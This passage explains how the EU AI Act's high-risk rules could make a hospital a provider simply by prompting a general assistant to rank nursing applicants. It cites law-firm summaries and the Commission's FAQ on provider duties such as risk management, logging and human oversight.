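A separate rule applies to AI systems, which include both a model and the software around it. The law firm Freshfields points out that under this rule, an organisation that puts a general system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This can happen without any change to the weights.

Suppose the hospital's personnel department prompts the general assistant to rank applicants for nursing jobs. Draft guidance that Mayer Brown summarises treats a ranking tool as high-risk if its scores are the main basis for decisions about candidates. The hospital could therefore take on a provider's duties by writing a prompt, even though fine-tuning the same model on thousands of drug questions would not make the hospital a model provider.

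The rules for high-risk uses in employment apply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists requirements for providers of high-risk systems, including managing risks, keeping logs, controlling data quality and ensuring human oversight. A substantial modification may also require a new compliance assessment. The hospital would have to consider whether a later change to the ranking instructions counted as substantial.
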